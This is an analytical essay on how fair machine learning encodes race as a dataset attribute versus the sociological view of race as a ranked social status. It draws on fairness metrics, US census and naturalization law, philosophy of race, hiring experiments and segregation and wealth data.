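# Race as a Ranked Social Status in Fair Machine Learning

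## How fair machine learning represents race

Fair machine learning is a branch of computer science that measures differences in how automated decisions treat groups of people and develops methods to reduce them. It usually focuses on high-stakes decisions, such as those about loans, job applications, college admissions, and criminal justice. Many of its researchers publish at the annual ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Race is central to this work, and most methods represent it as a column in a data table, with one value for each person, alongside columns for income or address.

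Some researchers, drawing on sociology, object to recording race as a column in a dataset. They argue that American racial categories are positions in a ranking, and that a method that stores them as a personal characteristic misses why they matter for fairness. Judging this objection requires some idea of what the column does in practice, which a bank's loan decisions can illustrate.

### Learning from past cases

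Most fairness methods concern supervised learning, in which a programmer gives a computer past cases with recorded outcomes. The computer fits a rule that predicts those outcomes from other facts about each case, adjusting the rule until a numerical penalty for wrong predictions is as small as possible. An institution then applies the rule to new cases.

The set-up uses four symbols. X stands for the features, the facts used to make the prediction, such as income or address. Y is the true outcome. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the prediction, or the decision that follows from it. A is the protected attribute, which records membership of a group that law or policy protects from discrimination. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses lending as its running example. In a setting like this, Y = 1 means that a person repays the loan, and Ŷ = 1 means that the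 bank approves it.

In an invented example, a bank has records on twenty past borrowers, ten in group 0 and ten in group 1, and knows one feature of each borrower, whether they live in the north or south of town.

| Group (A) | District (X) | Borrowers | Repaid (Y = 1) | Approvals under the rule (Ŷ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | North | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 | South | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | North | 4 | 2 | 4 |
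| 1 | South | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Eight of the twelve northerners repaid, as did four of the eight southerners. If the bank wants at least a 60 percent chance of repayment, the crude rule it learns from these records is to lend in the north and refuse in the south. The last column shows the result of applying that rule to the same twenty people.

### Three definitions of fairness

Researchers have proposed many tests for whether such a rule is fair. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives compact versions of the three that matter most here.

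The simplest is fairness through unawareness, which an algorithm satisfies if it makes no explicit use of A, so that Ŷ depends on X alone. The bank's rule passes because it uses only the district. But eight in ten members of group 0 live in the north, compared with four in ten members of group 1, so district is a useful predictor of group. Hardt and colleagues call this a redundant encoding and consider unawareness ineffective because of it. According to *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026), postal code, employment history and spending patterns often stand in for race in real credit scoring after a lender has removed race from the inputs.

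Demographic parity looks at results instead. It requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the share of group 0 that gets a loan. Here that share is 8/10, or 0.8, compared with 4/10, or 0.4, in group 1, so the rule fails by a wide margin.

Equal opportunity, the definition that Hardt and colleagues introduced, makes the same comparison among the people who repay:

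P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The rule approves six of the eight members of group 0 who repaid, a rate of 0.75, and two of the four members of group 1 who repaid, a rate of 0.5. So the rule fails this test too, though by a smaller margin. The calculation leaves out people who defaulted.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are both parity measures, which compare a statistic between groups, but they can disagree. If the bank had also approved one southerner from group 1 who went on to repay, equal opportunity would hold, at 6/8 in the other group and 3/4 in group 1, but the approval rates would be 0.8 and 0.5. If it had instead approved the four southerners from group 1 who defaulted, demographic parity would hold, at 0.8 in both groups, but half of the reliable borrowers in group 1 would still have been denied loans. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank can satisfy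 demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval percentages match.

They also object that demographic parity can rule out perfect predictions. A bank that foresaw every repayment would approve eight people in group 0 and four in group 1, so it would fail demographic parity without making a mistake, though it would pass equal opportunity. Whether this counts in favour of equal opportunity depends on how far one trusts Y, the recorded outcome. Kusner and colleagues warn that Y may itself reflect past discrimination, in which case a test that relies on Y will reflect it too.

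Both repairs in the example require treating southerners in group 1 differently from southerners in group 0. Because the bank has only the district and the group on file, it can do that only by using A, which means giving up unawareness.

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic et al., 2026) still lists demographic parity and equal opportunity among the most widely used measures of group fairness. Newer work mostly extends them. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) allows the protected attribute A to take any number of values, requires equality between every pair of groups, and uses the largest gap as the score.

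### A bare label

The calculations do not depend on who groups 0 and 1 are. The groups could be white and Black Americans, men and women, or right-handed and left-handed people, and every figure would be the same. Checking demographic parity or equal opportunity requires only a count of how often each combination of A, Y and Ŷ occurs.

That leaves out three things about the A column. The first is who filled it in, which could be the applicant, a clerk who glanced at the applicant, or software that guessed from a surname. The second is why this group is protected and left-handed people, for example, are not. Kusner and colleagues openly state that whether an attribute is protected is "taken as a primitive", meaning that the analyst settles it before the mathematics starts. The third is which of the two groups stands higher in society, since both equations stay the same when the 0s and 1s are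 swapped.

Authors sometimes state in words which group ranks higher. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, describes a stock phrase in technical papers that defines A as a protected attribute "(e.g., race or gender)" and A = 1 as the privileged group. The two equations above, however, do not use this ranking. Wang also points out that the "e.g." treats race and gender as interchangeable.

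### The attribute view and what speaks for it

This practice rests on what can be called the attribute view, that race is a characteristic of the individual, whether the individual declared it or somebody else recorded it. Hardly anyone argues for this view. It comes from the format of the data, where each row is a person and each column is a fact about that person. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) observe that terms such as "protected category" and "sensitive feature" mostly refer only to variables in a dataset. Moss (2019), in *Translation Tutorial*, a teaching session for the field's own conference, said the community seemed to be working "entirely without a theory of race". Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that the field treats race as a fixed attribute and so plays down the institutions and relations that produce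 racial inequality.

The critics have a point, but the attribute view has survived for practical reasons, and they are decent ones.

Fair machine learning can apply one method to many groups. A team that has built software to compare approval rates by race can use it for sex, age or disability by changing a single column. Wang criticizes this habit but concedes that ease of implementation often determines whether anyone measures a disparity at all. Wang also concedes that adding a neglected characteristic such as disability to an existing system may bring it more attention than waiting for a purpose-built one. Grazioso and colleagues treat every combination of race and sex as a separate group, so Black women become one more value of the group variable A.

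A shared format should also let readers tell which of two systems does better, provided that both laboratories compute the same gap on the same categories. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2020 that dealt with fairness and mentioned race. Of these, 36 formally defined race in some way, and 12 of the 36 left the groups abstract, for users of the method to specify. The other 24 used 14 different sets of racial categories, and only 9 of the 24 gave any reason for their choice. So papers with comparable formulas often apply them to racial groups that are not comparable.

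Wang names compliance with anti-discrimination law as one of the biggest motives for using fairness methods. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, a duty that takes effect for many such systems on 2 December 2027. The Act does not specify how to measure bias, as Grazioso and colleagues note, but European law on indirect discrimination already compares people who share a protected characteristic with everyone else, and a parity measure makes the same kind of comparison. A company that has to show a regulator something can easily produce a difference between two percentages. Grazioso and colleagues add that a statistical gap does not by itself establish discrimination, and that the absence of a gap does not rule it out.

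### The status view

The rival account, the status view, holds that racial categories are ranked social positions, assigned to people and tied to unequal rewards. Its main statement in this field is *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019), which describes racial classification in the United States as "a system of inherently unequal status categories", with whites the most privileged and Black people stigmatised. If this account is right, the A column records something closer to a person's assigned place in an unequal order than to a trait like height, and researchers who use a fairness method that overlooks this may misread the results.

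The argument depends on the difference between racial identity, the race people take themselves to be, and ascription, the race others assign to them. Benthall and Haynes mention a Latin American of European ancestry who moves to the United States and there "becomes a Hispanic". For example, a man with four Italian grandparents might grow up in Buenos Aires thinking of himself as white, among people who agree. When he moves to Texas, a landlord hears his accent and classifies him as Hispanic (a label that the US census treats as an ethnicity, though many Americans use it as a race). The race ascribed to him has changed even if his racial identity has not, and a landlord who prefers other tenants would turn him away because of that ascription.

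A bank's data may list the same man as "white" if he fills in the loan form himself and "Hispanic" if a clerk does it. Both entries fit the attribute view, which does not distinguish between sources. Hanna and colleagues draw on a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth that does. Under this scheme, a person's own sense of identity suits research on voting or political mobilisation, while the race that others perceive suits research on discrimination. Fairness methods mostly deal with discrimination, which is a reason to check which kind of race data a dataset contains.

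Benthall and Haynes exaggerate when they write that computer scientists treat ranked categories simply as categories of personal identity. Of the 60 papers Abdu and colleagues examined, 25 described racial groups in terms of status, with words like "privileged" or "marginalized", 27 in terms of legal protection, and 4 in terms of personal identity. Many researchers evidently know that the groups are unequal and say so. The criticism applies much better to the equations than to the prose around them, because the variable A enters demographic parity as a 0 or a 1 regardless of what a paper's introduction says about privilege.

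Benthall and Haynes' argument is also specific to the United States, and its central case is the category Black, set against white. Racial categories elsewhere have different histories. For instance, Latin American countries with a history of slavery commonly use a Black category, whereas those without one organise their distinctions more around Indigenous descent. Within the United States, the pairing matches practice in the technical literature, since 11 of the 24 papers with specific categories in Abdu and colleagues' sample used Black and white or close equivalents. But by Wang's figures, a scheme with only those two categories would have left out 11 percent of Americans in 2023, and an account of the ranking built on its two ends does not automatically establish where they rank.

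## The argument that American racial categories are ranks

The status view is a claim about what a word such as "Black" or "white" means when it appears on an American form. Benthall and Haynes support it with a history of the categories, and their reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. Law and custom made American racial categories.
2. Legislators and judges used the categories to decide who could be free, become a citizen and hold property.
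3. Other people assign a person to a category, whatever that person's own view.
4. The white category carries privilege, and the Black category carries stigma.
5. The ranking is therefore part of what the categories mean.

Statutes, court decisions and census manuals can confirm or refute much of steps 1 to 4. Step 5 is a philosophical claim that someone could reject while accepting all the history.

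### How law fixed the categories

Step 1 allows for ideas of race that are older than Congress. Benthall and Haynes trace popular ideas of racial difference in Western societies to the fifteenth century, and the familiar colour-coded groups to the late-eighteenth-century German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach. American lawmakers turned these loose ideas into official categories that carried consequences.

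The categories began in March 1790 with two statutes that Benthall and Haynes conflate. On 1 March the U.S. Congress passed *An Act providing for the enumeration of the Inhabitants*, which ordered the first census. The form had one column for the names of heads of families and five for counting people: free white males of sixteen and over, free white males under sixteen, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. (Benthall and Haynes speak of six categories but list these five.) Congress told the marshals to leave out "Indians not taxed". The form recorded sex only for white people and age only for white males, and it mixed colour with legal condition in a single set of columns. Congress wanted the figures in order to share out seats in the House of Representatives, for which the Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population, as Mount Vernon's *First United States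 Census 1790*, a history page from George Washington's estate, explains.

On 26 March 1790 the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to establish an uniform Rule of Naturalization*, which opened citizenship to any alien who was a "free white person", had lived in the country for two years and could show good character. Congress repealed the act in January 1795, but its successors kept the racial condition, which did not disappear entirely until 1952. Benthall and Haynes write that free white persons remained an officially protected category for 160 years. They are right about the wording, though the act itself lasted less than five years.

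Officials kept redrawing the other categories. According to Benthall and Haynes, the census used "mulatto" for people of mixed descent in 1870 and 1880, added "quadroon" in 1890, abandoned both in 1900, revived "mulatto" in 1910 and 1920, and dropped it for good in 1930. The U.S. Census Bureau's instructions to enumerators for the *1930 Census* (1930) also made "Mexican" a race. The label applied to anyone born in Mexico, or with parents born there, who was not definitely white, Negro, Indian, Chinese or Japanese. Ten years later, the Bureau told enumerators to treat Mexicans as white unless they were definitely Indian or of another nonwhite race.

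The obvious alternative to step 1 is that the law only recognised groups that already existed in nature. Kaplan (2024), in *Race and Racialized Populations*, examines a study often cited as evidence for this, in which Noah Rosenberg and colleagues used software to sort human genomes into clusters in 2002. When they asked for five clusters, the result roughly matched the continents. But researchers choose the number of clusters, and Kaplan points out that going from five to six adds about as much information as going from four to five. The result also depends on whose genomes are included. Africa contains more genetic variation than the rest of the world combined, and when some samples with better African coverage are sorted into seven clusters, five are within Africa and two cover everyone else. Kaplan accepts that populations differ biologically and that one can often guess from biological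 facts how Americans would classify someone, but objects that genetics gives no reason to single out the census's groups.

Brewer (2025), in *Race as a Regulatory Kind*, adds that some of the apparent confirmation is circular. Some forensic and biomedical researchers take their reference populations from census or passport categories, then feed them into software whose output appears to confirm the same categories. A "regulatory kind" is Brewer's term for a category that looks stable because institutions keep sorting people by it. That description fits what Congress and the Census Bureau were doing, and step 1 seems sound.

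### Freedom, citizenship and property

Slavery is the clearest support for step 2. In *Whiteness as Property* (1993), the legal scholar Cheryl Harris argues that slavery gave whiteness economic value, because being white protected a person from becoming someone else's property. She argues that after abolition, courts kept protecting the advantages white people had come to expect.

*Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Supreme Court approved "separate but equal" railway carriages, contains an almost literal example of race as a rank. Homer Plessy, who had one Black great-grandparent, argued that seating him with Black passengers took away his reputation as a white man, and that this reputation was property. The Court accepted for the sake of argument that it was property, but answered that a white man sent to the wrong carriage could sue for damages, whereas a coloured man had lost nothing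 because he had no right to the reputation.

Citizenship worked in a similar way for immigrants. The original title of the 1790 naturalization bill linked naturalization to the right of aliens to hold land, according to DocsTeach's *Naturalization Act of 1790*. That link lasted, and Immigration History, an educational website, describes how the racial condition on naturalization created a class of "aliens ineligible for citizenship", mostly Asian immigrants, with limited rights to own property, have representation in court, work for the government and vote.

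Naturalization law does not fit a simple ranking. In 1870 Congress opened naturalization to people of African birth or descent but left Asians out. For the next several decades, a Black immigrant from Barbados could become an American citizen while a Japanese immigrant could not, even though Black citizens in the South were losing the vote and much else. Race governed who got what, but the order of the groups depended on the right or benefit in question.

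### Who assigns the category

Takao Ozawa tested the citizenship rule in 1914. He had lived in the United States, including Hawaii, for twenty years, had attended high school in Berkeley and spent nearly three years at the University of California, spoke English at home and sent his children to American schools. In *Ozawa v. United States* (1922), the Supreme Court accepted that his character and education qualified him but ruled against him. It held that the words "white person" set "a racial and not an individual test". It also rejected skin colour as the test, because some Anglo-Saxons are darker than many members of the "brown or yellow races" and judging by colour would leave no practical line between races. The Court took "white" to mean "Caucasian" and held that Ozawa was not Caucasian.

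That seemed to help Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from Punjab whom some scientific authorities classed as Caucasian. A court in Oregon had already made him a citizen, and the federal government sued to cancel the certificate. In *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923), Justice George Sutherland, who had also written the Ozawa decision three months earlier, wrote that "white" was a word of common speech and that judges should read it as the "common man" would. Sutherland also had little respect for the science, noting that Blumenbach counted five races and Joseph Deniker twenty-nine. The Court ruled that Thind, though perhaps Caucasian, was not white because ordinary white Americans did not regard him as white.

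This is a clear example of ascription, because the test was how people already in the category saw each man. Neither man's view of himself counted, and in Thind's case neither did expert opinion about his ancestry.

Census enumerators did the same work on a larger scale, following written rules. The 1930 manual had a rule for every kind of mixed parentage:

| Parentage | Enumerator records | Exception |
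|---|---|---|
| White and Negro | Negro | None, however small the share of "Negro blood" |
| White and Indian | Indian | Very small share of "Indian blood", or accepted locally as white |
| White and any other race | The nonwhite parent's race | None |
| Negro and Indian | Negro | "Indian blood" predominates, and the community accepts the person as Indian |
| Any other two nonwhite races | The father's race | None |

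The first row is the one-drop rule, under which any known African ancestry makes a person Black. The U.S. Census Bureau now describes the change in racial classification as the biggest change to that year's questionnaire.

The rule in the last row stays the same when the groups change places. If "Chinese" and "Japanese" are swapped, the father's race still decides. Swapping "white" and "Negro" in the first row, by contrast, would make anyone with a trace of white ancestry white. The Bureau used its even-handed rule only where neither parent was white. If the categories had just been labels for different kinds of people, it would have had no reason to use a different rule for children with a white parent.

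*From "Mulatto" to the "One Drop Rule" (1870–1900)*, a historical study of the census, finds the same priority in earlier decades. In its account, the system existed to stop anyone of mixed origin from claiming to be white, and unions between members of subordinate groups were a secondary concern. "Mulatto" and "quadroon" were more specific categories than "Negro", but all three were non-white.

The table gives only a partial ranking, however. It sets white apart from every other category and treats Black ancestry more strictly than Indian ancestry, but it gives no way to tell whether a Filipino ranked above or below a Korean.

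### Privilege and stigma

Step 4 uses "stigma" in a technical sense. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, define it as labelling, stereotyping, separation, loss of status and discrimination occurring together where one side holds power. *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* presents these parts as a sequence in which people pick out a difference and label it, attach bad traits to the label, and use it to divide "us" from "them". Those with the label then lose standing and do worse in life.

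Segregation in the American South had every component of stigma. The one-drop rule supplied a label, the racial science of the time supplied stereotypes, and *Plessy* gave legal approval to the separation. Discrimination and loss of status followed in schools, courts and workplaces. The power condition explains why stigma ran in only one direction. Black Southerners in 1930 could label white people too, and no doubt many had a low opinion of them. But they could not shut white people out of schools or juries, so white people did not become a stigmatised group.

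The economist Glenn Loury adds in *The Anatomy of Racial Inequality* (2002) that observers who already attach a low meaning to blackness tend to attribute gaps in income or imprisonment to what Black people are like. They then feel little need to look for a cause in how society treats Black people.

The Supreme Court denied that it was ranking anyone. In Ozawa, it disclaimed any suggestion of "racial inferiority", and in Thind, it repeated the disclaimer and wrote of "merely racial difference". A defender of the attribute view could quote these lines as evidence that American law treated race as a plain characteristic.

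They are weak evidence, because the ranking was in the ruling's consequences. Whatever the justices thought of Japanese culture, Ozawa still could not become a citizen, which limited his rights. The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva generalises the point in *Rethinking Racism* (1997), which describes "racialized social systems", societies that partly organise their economic, political and social life by placing people in racial categories and give greater rewards to the category on top. Such a system can operate even if nobody in it expresses contempt.

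Thind's own lawyers seem to have understood that the case was about rank. They used his high caste to argue that he belonged with white Americans, telling the Court that a high-caste Hindu regarded the aboriginal people of India, as far as marriage was concerned, much as an American regarded "the negro".

### Old categories in civil rights law

*Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) ended legally required segregation in public schools, and in the 1960s Congress banned racial discrimination in voting and housing. Enforcing these laws required knowing who was Black and who was white, which is partly why the census continued to record race. Benthall and Haynes conclude that anti-discrimination law reified (treated as natural facts, and so strengthened) the categories that earlier law had created for subjugation.

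They take their framework from the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant, whose *Racial Formation in the United States* presents racial categories as the changing result of political struggle. The struggle consists of racial projects, which are efforts that give race a meaning and distribute resources along racial lines. In this framework, a racial project can be racist, anti-racist or neither. The 1790 Naturalization Act is racist because it helped create a structure of domination, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 is anti-racist because it helped undo one.

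The 2000 census, which let people mark "one or more" races for the first time, came out of such a struggle. The Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, and over the following decades parents of mixed-race children pressed for official recognition. In *Understanding Race with AI*, an essay for the magazine Public Books, Benthall and Haynes also note that Americans had by then been choosing their own categories on census forms for decades; before that, enumerators had judged race by sight.

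On paper this ended the 1930 rule, since a child of a Black parent and a white parent could now be recorded as both. But the old way of counting survived in civil rights enforcement. In March 2000 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal data standards, told agencies in Bulletin 00-02 to count a person who had marked white and one minority race under the minority race. Here the purpose was to protect such people, presumably on the reasoning that a landlord who turned one away would be reacting to the minority ancestry.

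This history supports steps 1 to 4 but makes step 5 harder to defend. If political struggle can change what racial categories are for, then their original purpose does not determine what they mean now.

### Does rank define race?

Two claims are easy to confuse here. The strong claim is that rank defines race, so a group that neither gained nor lost from racial sorting would not be a race. The weak claim is that American racial categories are unequal now but could become equal and remain the same categories.

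In their Public Books essay, Benthall and Haynes make the strong claim that racial categories are unequal "by definition". But their support for it is mostly historical, and a category can outlive the ranking it was made for. Germany's 1919 constitution abolished the privileges of the nobility and turned titles into parts of surnames, so "Graf", once a rank equivalent to "count", is now part of a name. "Black" and "white" have not yet lost their ranking in this way, but nothing in the history shows that they could not.

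In *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?* (2000), the philosopher Sally Haslanger proposes that races are racialised groups, and that a group is racialised when two conditions hold. First, its members occupy a subordinate or privileged economic, political, legal or social position. Second, people single them out for this treatment because of bodily features, real or imagined, that are taken as evidence of ancestry in a particular part of the world.

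The definition has several advantages. It explains why left-handed people are not a race, covers white people on the same terms as Black people, and works for societies that draw racial lines differently. It also accounts for the way others assign race to a person, since the features they go by may be imagined. Haslanger accepts that, by this definition, a society without racial hierarchy would have no races. Groups with a shared ancestry and way of life might remain, but they would be closer to what people now call ethnic groups.

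Haslanger proposes this definition as the concept of race that would be most useful to people who want to end racial injustice. She does not claim to have found it in ordinary speech, and people with other purposes may reasonably prefer another.

Kaplan prefers to say that there are no races, only racialised populations, which are groups that others believe to be races and treat accordingly. Kaplan compares races to witches in seventeenth-century New England, where people called some of their neighbours witches and punished them severely for it, though no one had the powers that the word implied. Similarly, nobody has the deep inherited nature that "race" has traditionally implied. This disagreement with Haslanger matters less for fairness research than it may seem, because Kaplan agrees that racialisation arranges people in a hierarchy of power and disagrees about whether to call the result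 "race".

### Race as identity and as culture

A more serious challenge comes from people who are proud to be Black. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whom Kaplan discusses, argues that where a society looks down on an identity, people with that identity may need to demand respect as members of the group. They write new "life-scripts", new ideas of how a person with this identity can live. Someone who uses "Black" in this spirit is rejecting a low position rather than describing themselves as holding one.

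Kaplan answers that the word then refers both to the population that others treat as Black and to a community built by people who claim the identity and share a history and experience. The two are easy to confuse because they have largely the same members, but only the first depends on ascription. Kaplan admits being least confident about this part of the argument, but it fits the contrast between racial identity and ascription. It also means that a single A column cannot be assumed to record both.

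The philosopher Chike Jeffers goes further in *The Cultural Theory of Race* (2013), which builds on the work of W. E. B. Du Bois. Jeffers grants that unequal power created races and remains the most important fact about them. But these groups have also developed ways of life, and Black people might want to preserve theirs after racism ends. By Haslanger's definition, they would stop being a race as soon as the groups were equal, whereas Jeffers thinks they would still be one and that this could be good.

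Nobody can test this, because the United States has always had a racial hierarchy. Still, Jeffers describes a future that many people can imagine and some hope for, and a definition should not rule it out without a good reason. Usefulness in fighting injustice is one reason, but the weak claim is just as useful for that wherever the ranking still exists. The strong claim is defensible as a proposal about how to use a word, but it goes beyond what the evidence from American history supports.

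### More than one ladder

Both claims rely on the idea that a whole category can have a rank, which some sociologists doubt. In *Ethnicity without Groups* (2002), Rogers Brubaker criticises treating ethnic and racial groups as solid units with clear edges and common interests. Brubaker would rather study when and how people come to act as a group. In *For an Analytic of Racial Domination* (1997), Loïc Wacquant objects that scholars import the everyday American idea of race into their theories. Wacquant would break racial domination into mechanisms such as categorisation, discrimination and segregation, and examine each one.

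Their warning applies to the status view too. Benthall and Haynes cite studies in which schools and the criminal justice system treated lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned ones, so treatment varies within a category. But categories can be ranked even if their members are not alike. A general outranks a captain even though some captains are richer and better liked, and an employer who throws out applications from Black candidates need not believe they share anything beyond the label. Brubaker himself recommends studying categories and their effects. The criticism does rule out reading the A column as a measure of how much disadvantage each person has suffered.

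Asian and Latino Americans raise a different problem. In *Two Axes of Subordination* (2017), the psychologists Linda Zou and Sapna Cheryan found that they needed two scales to describe the prejudice that different groups experience, rather than a single scale from high to low. One scale measures how inferior a group seems to others, and the other measures how foreign it seems.

| Group | Inferior or superior | Foreign or American |
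|---|---|---|
| White Americans | Superior | American |
| Black Americans | Inferior | Relatively American |
| Latino Americans | Inferior | Foreign |
| Asian Americans | Relatively superior | Foreign |

Zou and Cheryan found this pattern in people's reports of the prejudice they had faced and in the content of common stereotypes. The pattern also helps explain why the law after 1870 allowed Black immigrants to become citizens but excluded Ozawa, whose abilities nobody in the case disputed.

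The status view can accommodate this result, because Haslanger's definition refers to subordination or privilege along "some dimension", which allows for several. But Benthall and Haynes's ranking, with whites at the top and Black people at the bottom, then describes only one of the scales. White Americans are at the favourable end of both scales and Latino Americans are at the unfavourable end of both. Black Americans rank above Asian Americans on one scale and below them on the other, so a researcher who ranks these two groups has to specify the scale.

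### Which claim the design argument needs

Benthall and Haynes want their account of race to change how engineers design systems. They argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, and that a system that uses racial labels, even to help, will strengthen the unequal categories.

The first half needs only the weak claim. If people in the lower-ranked category now live in poorer districts and have less wealth, a system that learns from districts and wealth will reproduce those differences. This holds whether the ranking is part of the meaning of "Black" or just a persistent fact about the United States. The complaint that fairness formulas do not represent which group ranks higher also needs only the weak claim, because it relies only on the groups' present standing. The weak claim is hard to deny, given the large gaps researchers still measure between Black and white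 Americans.

The second half depends on the strong claim. If "Black" means a low position, then every use of the label seems to put someone in that position again, and so Benthall and Haynes can write that there is "nothing fair about racial categories". This does not follow from the weak claim. A bank that used racial data to find and close a gap in its lending might weaken the ranking while leaving the labels in place, and a future like the one Jeffers describes could begin this way. It then becomes an empirical question whether official use of the labels strengthens or weakens the ranking. Benthall and Haynes acknowledge that they have only a hypothesis about how their own alternative would affect the politics of race.

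Even the strong claim would not settle that question. On Haslanger's definition, rank lies in how people treat those whose bodies they take as a sign of a certain ancestry. Recording someone's race in a database is not in itself such treatment, just as recording a diagnosis does not cause the illness. Labels may well have harmful side effects, as diagnoses sometimes do, but showing this takes evidence about how institutions use them. Removing the labels would not be enough to end the ranking either, because a group that society marks out by ancestry and keeps in a lower position meets Haslanger's definition whatever it is called, even if it has no name.

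## How the ranking reproduces itself

The laws that built the ranking are gone, but Black and white Americans still differ widely in where they live, what they earn and what they own. Something besides statute must be keeping the gaps open. Benthall and Haynes propose a cycle:

1. People ascribe a race to someone on the basis of appearance, ancestry and signs of class.
2. Those with different ascribed races end up in different neighbourhoods, schools, jobs and social circles.
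3. The separated groups meet unequal opportunities and do unequally well.
4. The unequal results give the racial categories their meaning, and people go on applying the categories to others.

Their Public Books essay adds that sorting ties each person's fate to the group's, and that people then use the resulting differences to justify the labels.

Benthall and Haynes admit that the cycle is an over-simplification, but their remedy depends on it. They want engineers to interrupt the cycle at segregation, which makes sense only if segregation perpetuates inequality. Each step in the cycle is a causal claim, and a gap between two groups is not enough to confirm it.

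### What a name does to a job application

Hiring experiments can test whether an ascribed race, by itself, changes how people treat someone. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 84,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. They aimed for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and most jobs received eight applications in four pairs. In each pair, they randomly gave one application a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They also randomised work histories and schools.

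Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. Parents of different incomes choose different names, so employers might have been reacting to class. Kline and colleagues therefore compared first names within each racial group and found no significant differences in contact rates. This suggests that employers were more likely reacting to race, though the test could have missed a real difference between names.

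These applicants were fictitious, so they had no racial identity. The employers were responding to the race they ascribed to each name.

White applicants received 9 percent more callbacks than Black applicants here, a smaller gap than in most earlier experiments. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues pooled American studies in 2017 and found that white applicants typically received 36 percent more. The gap also varied by company. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, while companies that contacted applicants from a central office had much smaller gaps. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black names, using a method that should be wrong about roughly one of them at most.

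This is strong evidence that ascription leads to worse treatment, but it doesn't fit the cycle well. Because the applicants' schools and addresses did not differ by race, ascribed race led to the lost job directly rather than through segregation. Benthall and Haynes's diagram does not include this direct effect. A country could integrate every neighbourhood and still have employers who discard applications from people with Black names.

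### Measuring segregation

Housing agents treat people differently by race too. *Housing Discrimination against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (2013), by Margery Turner and colleagues, reports more than 8,000 paired tests conducted in 28 metropolitan areas for the federal housing department. In each test, a white person and an equally qualified person from a minority group asked about the same advertised home. Agents mentioned roughly 11 percent fewer homes to Black renters than to white renters, and showed roughly 18 percent fewer homes to Black buyers than to white buyers.

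The most common measure of the separation that results is the dissimilarity index, D:

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals for the whole city. An invented city with three neighbourhoods shows how it works.

| Neighbourhood | White residents | Black residents | Share of all white residents | Share of all Black residents | Difference |
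|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 600 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Centre | 300 | 60 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| River | 100 | 120 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The differences add up to 1.0, and D is half of that, 0.5, so half of one group would have to move for both groups to be distributed across the neighbourhoods in the same proportions. If 100 of the 200 Black residents moved from River to Hill, every neighbourhood would have the same racial mix and D would be 0.

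Swapping the two groups does not change the index D, so D measures how separated the groups are but not which one has the better neighbourhoods. D also does not depend on where neighbourhoods are, so a mostly Black neighbourhood counts the same whether it borders white neighbourhoods or other Black ones.

*The Persistence of Segregation in the Metropolis* (Logan and Stults, 2021) puts the average Black-white segregation index for American metropolitan areas at about 0.55 in 2020, down from about 0.79 in 1970. Sociologists usually call anything above 0.6 very high, so the average has fallen from well above that threshold to just below it. The decline does not show how much of today's separation comes from discrimination. House prices also sort people, and the economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that even mild preferences about neighbours can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods.

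### What separation does

Segregated cities differ from integrated ones in many other ways, so comparing the two is a poor test of whether segregation causes inequality. In *The Wrong Side(s) of the Tracks* (2011), the economist Elizabeth Ananat addressed this problem by using the layout of railway tracks. Nineteenth-century railway companies had divided some cities outside the South into many more parcels than others, before many Black people lived there. When Black Southerners moved north in the twentieth century, the cities with more parcels became more segregated. Ananat found that this extra segregation raised poverty among Black residents and lowered it among white residents. Her study is good causal evidence that sorting leads to unequal outcomes, at least for that period.

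Outcomes differ most in wealth, which is what a household owns minus what it owes. *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) gives the latest figures, in 2025 dollars, from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve runs every three years.

| Year | White median | Black median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $158,000 | $22,400 | 7.1 |
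| 2001 | $224,900 | $35,500 | 6.3 |
| 2013 | $197,700 | $18,400 | 10.7 |
| 2022 | $311,900 | $49,100 | 6.4 |
| 2025 | $332,100 | $36,800 | 9.0 |

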